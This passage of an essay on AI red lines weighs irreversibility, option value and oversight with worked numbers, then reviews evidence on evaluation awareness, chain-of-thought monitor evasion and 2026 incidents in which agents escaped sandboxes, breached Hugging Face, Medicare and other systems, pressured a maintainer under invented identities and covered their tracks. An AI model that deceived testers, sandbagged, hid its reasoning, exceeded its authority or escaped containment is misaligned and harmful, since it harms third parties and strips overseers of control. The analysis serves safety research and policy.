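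These exceptions matter less for red lines than for most environmental policy. The original result holds for all-or-nothing choices, and a ban on self-replication is close to one. Legislators limiting logging, by contrast, can choose any number of trees. The exceptions would matter more for a treaty that capped capability or computing power, because its drafters could set the cap at any level.

A more serious difficulty is that delay can also cause irreversible losses. The example already counts one permanent loss, the first 10, but there may be others. If the system would have helped doctors treat a fatal disease, patients will die during the wait. Waiting remains better only if these further losses total less than 20. Sunstein argues more generally that every option in a decision may bring irreversible losses. For example, a country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations,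 which carry their own irreversible risks.

Money spent on precautions can be unrecoverable too. The economist Charles Kolstad showed in 1996 that if firms cannot recover what they invest in controlling pollution, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to invest less in control now. A ban on a kind of AI system might similarly leave a company with little use for the data centres it had built for that system, or push skilled engineers into other work. Most of these losses would be smaller and easier to repair than those that supporters of red lines fear.

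A rival can remove the advantage of waiting. Suppose a second country irrevocably permits the same system while the first one waits, and an unsafe system would harm both. The first country still gains 50 if the system proves safe, but it now loses 150 if the system proves unsafe, so the expected value of waiting is only 10. If its own permission would not add to the danger, the first country does better to permit the system too, for an expected value of 20. The second country can reason the same way about the first. Each could expect 40 if both waited, so the irreversibility effect supports an agreement between countries much more strongly than it supports restraint by one country alone.

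It should be possible to change such an agreement. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open. That aim is a reason to oppose both a treaty that nobody could amend and a system that nobody could recall. However, a treaty can include a date for its own review, and governments that lift a ban after ten years can still permit most of what they had forbidden.

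### What "irreversible" means

Sunstein objects that every act is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Somebody who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never work this afternoon. If a government delays drilling for oil by five years, nobody can ever use that oil during those five years. If that sense counted, a rule against irreversible acts would forbid everything, including the decision to obey it.

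He answers that whether an act is irreversible depends on how narrowly one describes it. A couple who take a holiday in Greece one July cannot undo having gone, but they can go somewhere else the next year. Environmentalists who worry about irreversibility mean large, harmful changes that are more or less permanent. Irreversibility in this sense is still a matter of degree, because people can restore some damaged land at great expense.

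Even a permanent change may not matter much. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but not serious. On this reading, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but is not a reason for concern by itself. Sunstein compares this to the rule that American courts issue a preliminary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to suffer harm that is serious as well as irreparable.

Sunstein thinks economists use "irreversible" in a more distinctive sense. Without that sense, the irreversibility ground would add little to the ordinary advice to avoid large harms. In economics, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, meaning money that the investor cannot get back. The investor also gives up the chance to wait for new information, and should count that chance as part of the price. Sunstein's later paper *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes the resulting precaution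 as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives.

This gives a good reply to the objection that every act is irreversible. In the sense that matters here, an act is irreversible to the extent that it takes away options people might later have good reason to want. The tennis player loses an afternoon but hardly any future choices. A developer who lets a system spread to computers that nobody can trace loses the option of stopping it, which would be valuable if bad news about the system came later.

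Sunstein takes a further sense of irreversibility from environmental ethics. When a species dies out, people object to more than the size of the loss. They think something unique has gone, and that no sum of money or other good is really equivalent to it. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable. Sunstein does not mean that they are infinitely valuable, and he says recognising them does not by itself determine what anyone should do.

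Some of the losses people fear from AI are of this kind. A world where humans no longer make the important decisions would differ from today's in more than its level of welfare, and many people would refuse to put a price on the difference. They may be right, but their refusal does not settle how much risk of such a loss is acceptable, since people accept small risks to their own lives every time they drive. The economists' sense of irreversibility is more useful for that question, while incommensurability helps explain why so many people consider the loss unacceptable.

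### Waiting for evidence in a model of AI adoption

Two economic models apply this reasoning to AI and lead to rather different advice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. For example, they suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

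A planner who wants the best outcome for society adopts the new technology in a sector when

*immediate gain > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck.*

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever occur, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes the continuing damage and the output the old technology would have produced. If switching back is always possible, η and the right-hand side are both zero, and the planner adopts the new technology as soon as it is more productive. Because the planner is risk-neutral, all the caution in the model comes from irreversibility.

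Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. In a numerical example from Acemoglu and Lensman, the chance of disaster starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 percent. The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, reaching every sector after about 40 years.

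When Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year rather than 2.6, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster progress also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of that value. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress does not justify slower adoption.

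In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. A social media company, for instance, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. In the model, a government could improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough.

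Such a policy resembles a red line while it lasts, but it is meant to end. If no disaster occurs, every sector eventually adopts the new technology. Acemoglu signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but his model with Lensman supports a delay of uncertain length rather than a permanent ban.

The figures of 40 and 60 years should not carry much weight. Acemoglu and Lensman call the work a first attempt and say the values they had to choose are very uncertain. They measure damage in lost output, which suits mass unemployment better than human extinction. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, and waiting looks much less attractive without that assumption.

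### Learning by using the technology

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its main model, regulators find out whether AI is harmful only if people use it, and wider use makes them more likely to discover any harm. Gans calls this "learning by doing" and contrasts it with "lab learning", which requires no real-world use. Regulators choose how much adoption to allow in each of two periods.

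Suppose, again for illustration, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 2. Regulators think it is 60 percent likely to be harmful, and they count the second period at 90 percent of its value. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − (0.6 × 2), a loss of 0.2. But regulators also learn from it whether AI is harmful. They then withdraw AI if it is harmful, and otherwise keep it and gain another 1. The expected gain in the second period is 0.9 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.36, which is more than the 0.2 loss. Regulators who expect AI to do more harm than good should therefore still permit it to find out, as long as they can withdraw it.

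Irreversibility changes the result. The table shows how being able to learn affects the amount of AI that regulators should allow in the first period. Optimistic regulators are those who, before learning anything, expect the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How regulators learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By watching AI in use | Allow more | Optimists allow less; pessimists may allow more |
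| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists allow less; pessimists make no change |

The case for caution therefore holds under both kinds of learning, but only for regulators who would otherwise have gone ahead. Learning by doing may give pessimistic regulators, who would have permitted nothing, a reason to permit a little.

The government in the earlier example is an optimist, since permitting the system without knowing whether it is safe has a positive expected value. If it can learn only from use, waiting brings no information and is worth 10, while irrevocable permission is worth 20. A trial might do better than either. Suppose that the government irrevocably permits a tenth of the planned use, that this reveals whether the system is safe, and that benefits and harm are proportional to use. The trial brings a benefit of 1 at once, an expected benefit of 40 later, and an expected harm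 of 3 from the chance that the system is unsafe. It is worth 38, nearly as much as learning whether the system is safe without using it.

This is a good argument for trying out a medical chatbot in a few hospitals, but a poor one for trying out self-replication. Gans assumes that damage is proportional to the scale of adoption, and Acemoglu and Lensman similarly limit it to the sectors that use the technology, but a system that can copy itself without permission may not stay within a trial. If a small trial could cause the full loss of 150, its expected value in the example falls from 38 to 11, barely more than that of waiting without learning anything. People can therefore learn about such systems only in a secure laboratory or by taking nearly the full risk.

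Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with many medicines and building materials. He expects them to work less well when AI interacts with human behaviour, because people adapt to it over time. A developer can test on isolated computers whether a model can copy itself, although the results would be less reliable if the model behaved differently under test. No laboratory can show how banks, armies and criminals would respond to a population of such copies. This is another reason to define a ban by a model's behaviour rather than by the consequences.

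Gans also points to measures that would limit any harm, such as investing in cybersecurity and in alternative AI designs that society could switch to. In a later paper, Gans finds that rules that apply after harm occurs, particularly liability, outperform advance restrictions in many situations. That finding probably applies to most uses of AI, though not to a permanent loss of human control or to damage that far exceeds what the company responsible could pay.

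### The Rio Declaration and mirror bacteria

Governments have already accepted irreversibility as a reason to act before the evidence is complete. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which they adopted at a UN environment conference in 1992, applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". For such threats, as Sunstein quotes the principle, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The UN climate convention of the same year contains a similar sentence.

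The principle is useful to supporters of AI red lines because they cannot prove that a self-replicating system would escape for good, and a rule like Rio's would not require them to. But Principle 15 forbids nothing in particular and, unlike a red line, asks only for cost-effective measures. It also applies to "serious *or* irreversible" damage, which taken literally would include minor harms that cannot be undone. Üzümcü's phrase, "serious and potentially irreversible", better describes what a treaty on AI should prevent.

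American law handles irreversible decisions mainly through procedure. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. According to Sunstein, the courts have insisted that agencies do this before making such commitments. An agency that has done so may still go ahead with the project.

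Biologists have gone further in the case of mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but known organisms build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria. If they spread in the wild, removing them might be impossible.

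The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless there is compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They included mirror bacteria with built-in safety mechanisms, and asked funders not to support work aimed at creating any of them. Some of the signatories, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had previously worked towards mirror cells. Discussion continued at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. One difficult question has been how early in the research to set limits, because individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines, but some of the techniques for making them would also bring scientists closer to a mirror cell.

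This is a closer precedent for AI than the Rio Declaration because it names something that nobody should make. It also has no exception for researchers with permission. The bacteria would be just as dangerous if a careful university created them with approval from its ethics committee and government. The Beijing clause on self-replication, by contrast, allows copying that humans approve and assist.

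The precedent has limits. The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and no industry depended on them, so the people who agreed to stop gave up much less than AI companies would. The call was also a recommendation by scientists, not a treaty, and it does not cover how governments would catch a laboratory that ignored it.

### Forbidding what cannot be taken back

On the irreversibility ground, nobody should take an irreversible step that could cause serious harm, no matter who approved it. In the worked example, irrevocable permission is worth 20 whether a developer, a regulator or a parliament grants it. Approval makes a difference only if the people who give it have learned something about the system's safety that the developer did not know.

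The irreversibility effect means that an irreversible step needs a stronger justification, but it does not by itself justify a rule without exceptions. In the example, the government should permit the system irrevocably if the immediate benefit is greater than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A benefit of 10 is too small to justify a 20 percent chance of losing 150, but it would justify a 5 percent chance. If the possible loss is 1,000,000 instead, the probability of harm must be below one in 100,000. Nobody today could credibly establish a probability that low for a new kind of AI system. With stakes of that size, a flat prohibition and a careful calculation would lead to the same decision in almost every case, and an interested party would find the prohibition much harder to manipulate.

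The two grounds support the same ban only while people don't know whether the systems it covers are harmful. If research showed beyond reasonable doubt that a kind of self-replicating system was harmless, forbidding it would no longer have quasi-option value, and a supporter of this ground should be willing to lift the ban. The scientists who wrote about mirror bacteria allowed that such evidence might emerge.

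A developer could also satisfy the rule by making the step reversible. In the example, if withdrawal always works, the value of permitting the system now rises from 20 to 50, which is more than the government could get by waiting. A company that wanted to release a self-copying system would have to show that it could find and delete every copy, including any on computers it did not own.

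## How far each reason depends on the other, and why both condemn deception

A company can delete every copy of a dangerous system only if someone knows where the copies are and can act on that knowledge, so making a step reversible requires oversight. People might in turn value oversight only because it lets them step in before harm becomes permanent, in which case the two grounds would be the same.

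The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) already combines the two grounds in its definition of loss of control, which covers cases where operators can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. Operators prevent and constrain outcomes through oversight, but they can revert an outcome only if it is reversible.

### Oversight as the option to intervene

On the first reduction, oversight is worth only as much as the ability to intervene that it gives people. A smoke alarm, similarly, is valuable because it gives the household a chance to put out the fire or leave the house. If it only recorded fires for the insurer, the household would have little reason to want it.

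The worked example can put a number on this. There, irrevocable permission is worth 20, waiting to learn whether the system is safe is worth 40, and permission with a withdrawal that always works is worth 50. Real withdrawals sometimes fail. Let *d* be the probability that overseers detect an unsafe system and withdraw it before it does the damage. Permission is then worth

*10 + (0.8 × 50) − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 150 = 20 + 30d.*

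This is more than 40 only if *d* is greater than two thirds. A government with worse overseers than that should wait.

A two-thirds success rate is harder to reach than it sounds, because every step of control has to work. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If each step works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole loop works about 73 percent of the time, and permission is narrowly better than waiting. At 85 percent per step, the loop works only about 61 percent of the time, and waiting is better.

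Detecting a problem can be much quicker than ending it. In September 2026, an agent OpenAI was training got around a block on internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. It may also be unclear whose job it is to intervene. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a developer's rules that name a role that can approve a model's temporary use before an audit ends. The public record names no role that can withdraw it.

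The threshold also rises with the stakes. If the possible loss is 1,500 instead of 150, *d* must be above about 97 percent. If it is 1,000,000, overseers must miss no more than one unsafe system in 20,000. The reduction therefore explains why ordinary supervision might be enough for a chatbot but far too little for a system that can copy itself across the internet.

The reduction also implies that oversight can be traded for other benefits, which its defenders may not like. In the example, perfect oversight adds 30 to the value of permission. If research cut the chance of danger from 20 percent to 1 percent, oversight would add only 1.5, and the government could reasonably give it up for a benefit worth 2. Anyone who accepts the reduction therefore has to justify an absolute ban by the size of the stakes, as on the irreversibility ground.

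### An option that nobody can use

An option is worth having only if its holder learns in time that they should use it, and can then do so. A thirty-day return policy, for example, doesn't help a customer whose kettle fails on the thirty-first day. This suggests the second reduction, that keeping options open matters only where people have oversight.

The government that waits in the example learns for certain whether the system is safe. Suppose instead that it has to rely on tests, which pass every safe system but catch an unsafe one only with probability *q*. It then permits whatever passes. Waiting is worth

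*(0.8 × 50) − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 150 = 10 + 30q.*

If *q* is below one third, this is less than the 20 from irrevocable permission. Option value then no longer favours delay, because the tests miss too much to make up for the first 10 that the government would give up by waiting.

Tests can also raise false alarms. If they fail a safe system with probability *f*, the government loses benefits worth 40*f* on average, and waiting is worth 10 + 30*q* − 40*f*. If one in ten safe systems fails, the tests must catch about 47 percent of the unsafe ones before waiting becomes the better choice.

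Testing before release is a kind of oversight. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, which divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. In the example, auditing mostly determines *q* and monitoring mostly determines *d*, while a good investigation should improve both for the next system.

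However, the reason to avoid irreversible outcomes can depend on oversight without being the same as the reason to preserve oversight. If people could learn nothing about AI, they would lose the special reason for delay, but human extinction would be just as bad and just as permanent. So the second reduction works for quasi-option value, which comes entirely from learning, but it doesn't show that permanent harm is bad because nobody supervised it.

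### What deception does to both

Many failures of oversight affect only one safeguard. A broken monitor, for example, does not affect the tests done before release. Deception is worse because a system that can hide its dangerous tendencies from testers can probably hide them from monitors too. Suppose that an unsafe system has a probability *c* of hiding the danger from everyone who examines it, and that overseers catch it otherwise.

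| Policy | Value if nobody is ever deceived | Value if the chance of deception is *c* | Value if deception is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now, withdraw if the danger comes to light | 50 | 50 − 30*c* | 20 |
| Wait and test, then decide | 40 | 40 − 30*c* | 10 |
| Permit now, irrevocably | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Complete deception lowers the value of the first two policies by 30 each. Under the first, it makes the power to withdraw worthless, and under the second, it means the government gains nothing by waiting. Both grounds therefore give good reason to condemn deception, one because oversight is lost and the other because learning is lost.

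Deception can also corrupt approval. Stix and colleagues warn that future AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more permissions or more access to tools.

The two grounds lead to different conclusions when deception is most complete. Waiting is then worth 10 and permission 20, so delay is the worse choice on economic grounds in the situation that most alarms supporters of red lines. The oversight ground does not weaken, because people have no oversight left over a system that can deceive them at will.

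A supporter of the irreversibility ground can answer that deception is evidence of danger. If a class of systems is found to deceive its testers, the government should probably be less than 80 percent confident that the class is safe. If its confidence falls below 70 percent, irrevocable permission is worth less than nothing and the government should refuse it. This is a good answer if somebody discovers the deception, but otherwise the government can only extrapolate from weaker systems that were caught deceiving.

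### A more cautious rule

The government could also stop relying on expected values. Nobody can really say that a new kind of AI system is 80 percent likely to be safe, and some philosophers and economists recommend more cautious rules when probabilities are this uncertain. The best known is maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

In the example, the worst outcome of irrevocable permission is −140, the first 10 minus the loss of 150. The government loses the full 150 if it waits and then permits a system that has fooled the tests, but it loses nothing if it never permits the system. Under maximin, permission is therefore ruled out even when deception is complete, which restores the ban.

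But the restored ban is a different one, because option value is a reason to wait for evidence, whereas maximin is a reason to refuse forever unless the evidence could rule out the worst case entirely. Maximin even ranks a long delay with excellent tests below immediate permission, because the delay's worst outcome is −150 rather than −140. Imperfect oversight makes no difference under maximin, since overseers who catch 99 out of 100 unsafe systems leave the worst outcome unchanged.

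Maximin also depends on which disasters people consider. If the forbidden system might have stopped a terrible pandemic, banning it also has a terrible worst outcome, and maximin could require allowing it. Maximin is most plausible where people can live well without the system's benefits and could not accept the worst outcome. These conditions fit uncontrolled self-replication better than AI for designing medicines.

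In the example, a milder rule would be enough to justify refusing permission. A government that gives extra weight to disasters, and so counts the loss as worse than 250, would refuse even if it expected to learn nothing. I find no reason in option value for that extra weight, which has to come from a view about how bad a permanent catastrophe would be. Without such a view, the ban would not be justified if deception were complete.

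### How well current systems deceive their overseers

Nobody has measured *d*, *q* or *c* for a real system. Counting the unsafe systems that tests catch leaves out those that pass. The available evidence is about whether deception is becoming easier. Much of it concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that has this ability and can deceive may appear harmless in tests and then behave differently in use.

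In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of what they called "covert actions", such as lying, withholding information and deliberately underperforming in tests. According to The Decoder, they measured these because models at the time could not yet carry out full schemes. In later work with Apollo Research, OpenAI found that models reasoned more about grading and oversight during some training meant only to make them more capable. Developers may therefore produce evaluation awareness without intending to.

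Newer models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also seem to act more often on their awareness of being tested. When the company examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits, it found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

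A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor (57 percent against 53). The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

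Chinese models have this problem too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that their evaluation awareness rose from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

Other findings are more encouraging. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, though, so the drop is only weak evidence that test awareness fell. The testing company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring in just 0.8 percent of its tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. That is good news if the model behaves the same way outside tests, but the figure alone cannot establish whether it does.

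Awareness can even make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. All six did so 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in roughly comparable real work. Models that guessed the purpose of the test succeeded 61 percent of the time, while those that thought it was checking whether they could resist malicious instructions succeeded 23 percent of the time, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. Errors like these raise *f*, the rate of false alarms, and so make waiting less valuable even though no model is hiding anything dangerous.

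Monitoring after release also has problems. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls this text better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating content. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

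OpenAI stresses that Astra was instructed to do this. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. It might have received fewer flags because it is harder to monitor, but a real improvement in behaviour is at least as likely an explanation. Astra may therefore be both less inclined to misbehave and more able to hide it. Being less inclined to misbehave makes an unsafe outcome less probable, while being more able to hide it lowers *d* if the outcome is unsafe.

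The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar trend in its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Asking the model is not a reliable substitute, because AISI caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

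Monitoring can fail without any deception. Infobae also reports that an OpenAI agent turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, and it interpreted the order as covering the alerts. The overseers lost information just as they would have if the agent had meant to hide it from them.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, is the clearest case of tests working as intended. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and exceeded its authority without checking back. OpenAI shelved the model. Waiting had value here because the company learned of these problems before taking a step it could not reverse.

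Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI plans to reuse the underlying model and reward correct behaviour in further training. That could remove all the deception, or only the kinds that the tests can find. Current systems seem far from deceiving people so completely that option value no longer supports delay, but nobody should be very confident of this, because people can discover only the attempts that fail.

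### A usurpation that does no harm

Even with perfect information, the first reduction would not account for all of the oversight ground. Suppose a nephew secretly takes over his uncle's bank account and invests the money better than the uncle ever did. The uncle would not have wanted to change any of the nephew's decisions, so he has lost no option he would have used. Most people would still say the nephew has wronged him.

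Someone who values oversight only as an option can reply that this reaction comes from ordinary life, where a nephew with secret access to his uncle's bank account is dangerous. That may be partly right, but if the uncle learned that the nephew could not possibly have stolen anything, he would stop worrying about his money and probably still want his account back. The republican objection to domination explains why he would want it back, since he had been living under a power he could not dismiss.

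People have begun to discuss the same question about AI on a much larger scale. In *AI #197* (December 2026), the blogger thezvi reports that many people share his opposition to handing the future over to AI, even to a superintelligence that shares human values. He also expects strong pressure for a handover, because every known alternative looks worse in some way. If he is right about the pressure, an objection based only on the risk of error would weaken as the systems became more reliable, and opponents of a handover would need the republican objection.

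### Whose options they are

Human overseers can also close off options while remaining fully in control. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Each company's choice would then have made oversight harder for everyone who came later, even if no AI system had disobeyed anyone.

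This problem doesn't arise in the worked example because a single government receives the benefits, bears the losses and holds the power to withdraw. In practice, a company often holds that power while the public bears most of the risk. Suppose the company receives all the benefits but bears only a fifth of the loss, 30 instead of 150. Permission is then worth 44 + 6*d* to the company, which beats waiting even if its overseers never catch anything. Perfect oversight is worth 6 to the company but 30 to everyone combined, so the company will probably spend too little on it.

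Outsiders often cannot tell how much a company spends on oversight or how well that oversight works. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026 that developers set their own limits on acceptable danger and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them. Companies also use their most powerful models internally for months before release. During those months, the public has an interest in being able to stop a model it may not know exists.

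Some companies have started to let outsiders examine their models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI may ask the assessors to remove confidential information from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and the assessors may explain how the removals affect their conclusions. The agreements give the public more knowledge, which should raise *q*, but OpenAI still decides whether to withdraw a model. Florida's attorney general has gone further by asking a state court to stop the company from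 training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget.

Moving the option to a government does not settle the matter either. If one state alone could switch off an AI system that the whole world relied on, that state would have kept its options open, but every other country would have to live with its decision. Option value cannot explain what is wrong with this, because it measures how many choices remain and how useful they are. An absolute monarch who can repeal any decree has many useful choices, and the objection is that his subjects have none. A supporter of the irreversibility ground who wants to keep options open for humanity therefore has to say who should hold them, and the republican case for oversight is the better guide to that question.

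## Escapes that were contained, and whether later ones could be

In mid-2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of a technology company, several other organisations and a government without their permission. Agents in a British government test also began to target real people. These episodes all ended without known serious harm, so they are the closest real examples of a contained escape, the case where the two grounds lead to different conclusions.

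Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that lost track of the agents. They had access to the records and good reason to study them, but they also had an interest in how their accounts were received.

### Hugging Face, July

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The models did not have the safeguards that OpenAI's commercial products have. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

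According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped on 8 July through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might hold the answers to their tests. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. They coordinated through an improvised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200, all in separate sandboxes.

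OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the tests, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the tests. When the agents' activity crashed the software service in early July, OpenAI took the service offline, and rebuilding it wiped the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents were on the internet again and had a new message board.

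Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach, who cites the company's own timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that three days later Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, and concerned different activity inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI staff connected the two on 20 July and began shutting things down.

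Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not make its private code secret again after the agents downloaded four repositories. The agents also copied some private data into public datasets, and deleting those copies can't undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read them.

### AISI's tests, July

Later that month the UK's AISI lost track of agents it was testing for the same kind of skill. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' misuse filters.

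In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

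This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. They could not withdraw messages that people had already read, although AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

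### Anthropic's tests, from April

Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic had asked the models to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional network and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

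In the most serious incident, Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the package site's automatic defences removed it. The third and newest model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

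The earliest incidents, in April, went undiscovered for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the organisations four days later. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

### Medicare, June

OpenAI took longer still to tell the Australian government about a breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body and turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got past the portal's restrictions, read parts of some internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

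OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing past runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs. Staff read the message the next day, twelve weeks after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

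Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept access.

| Episode | What the people responsible did not know | Time until they noticed | How it ended | What nobody could take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside another company | About two days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI later shut down the models | Private code and data that the agents had copied, some of it into public view |
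| AISI, 25–28 July | AISI did not know that agents were targeting real people | Three days | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert | Messages that people had already read |
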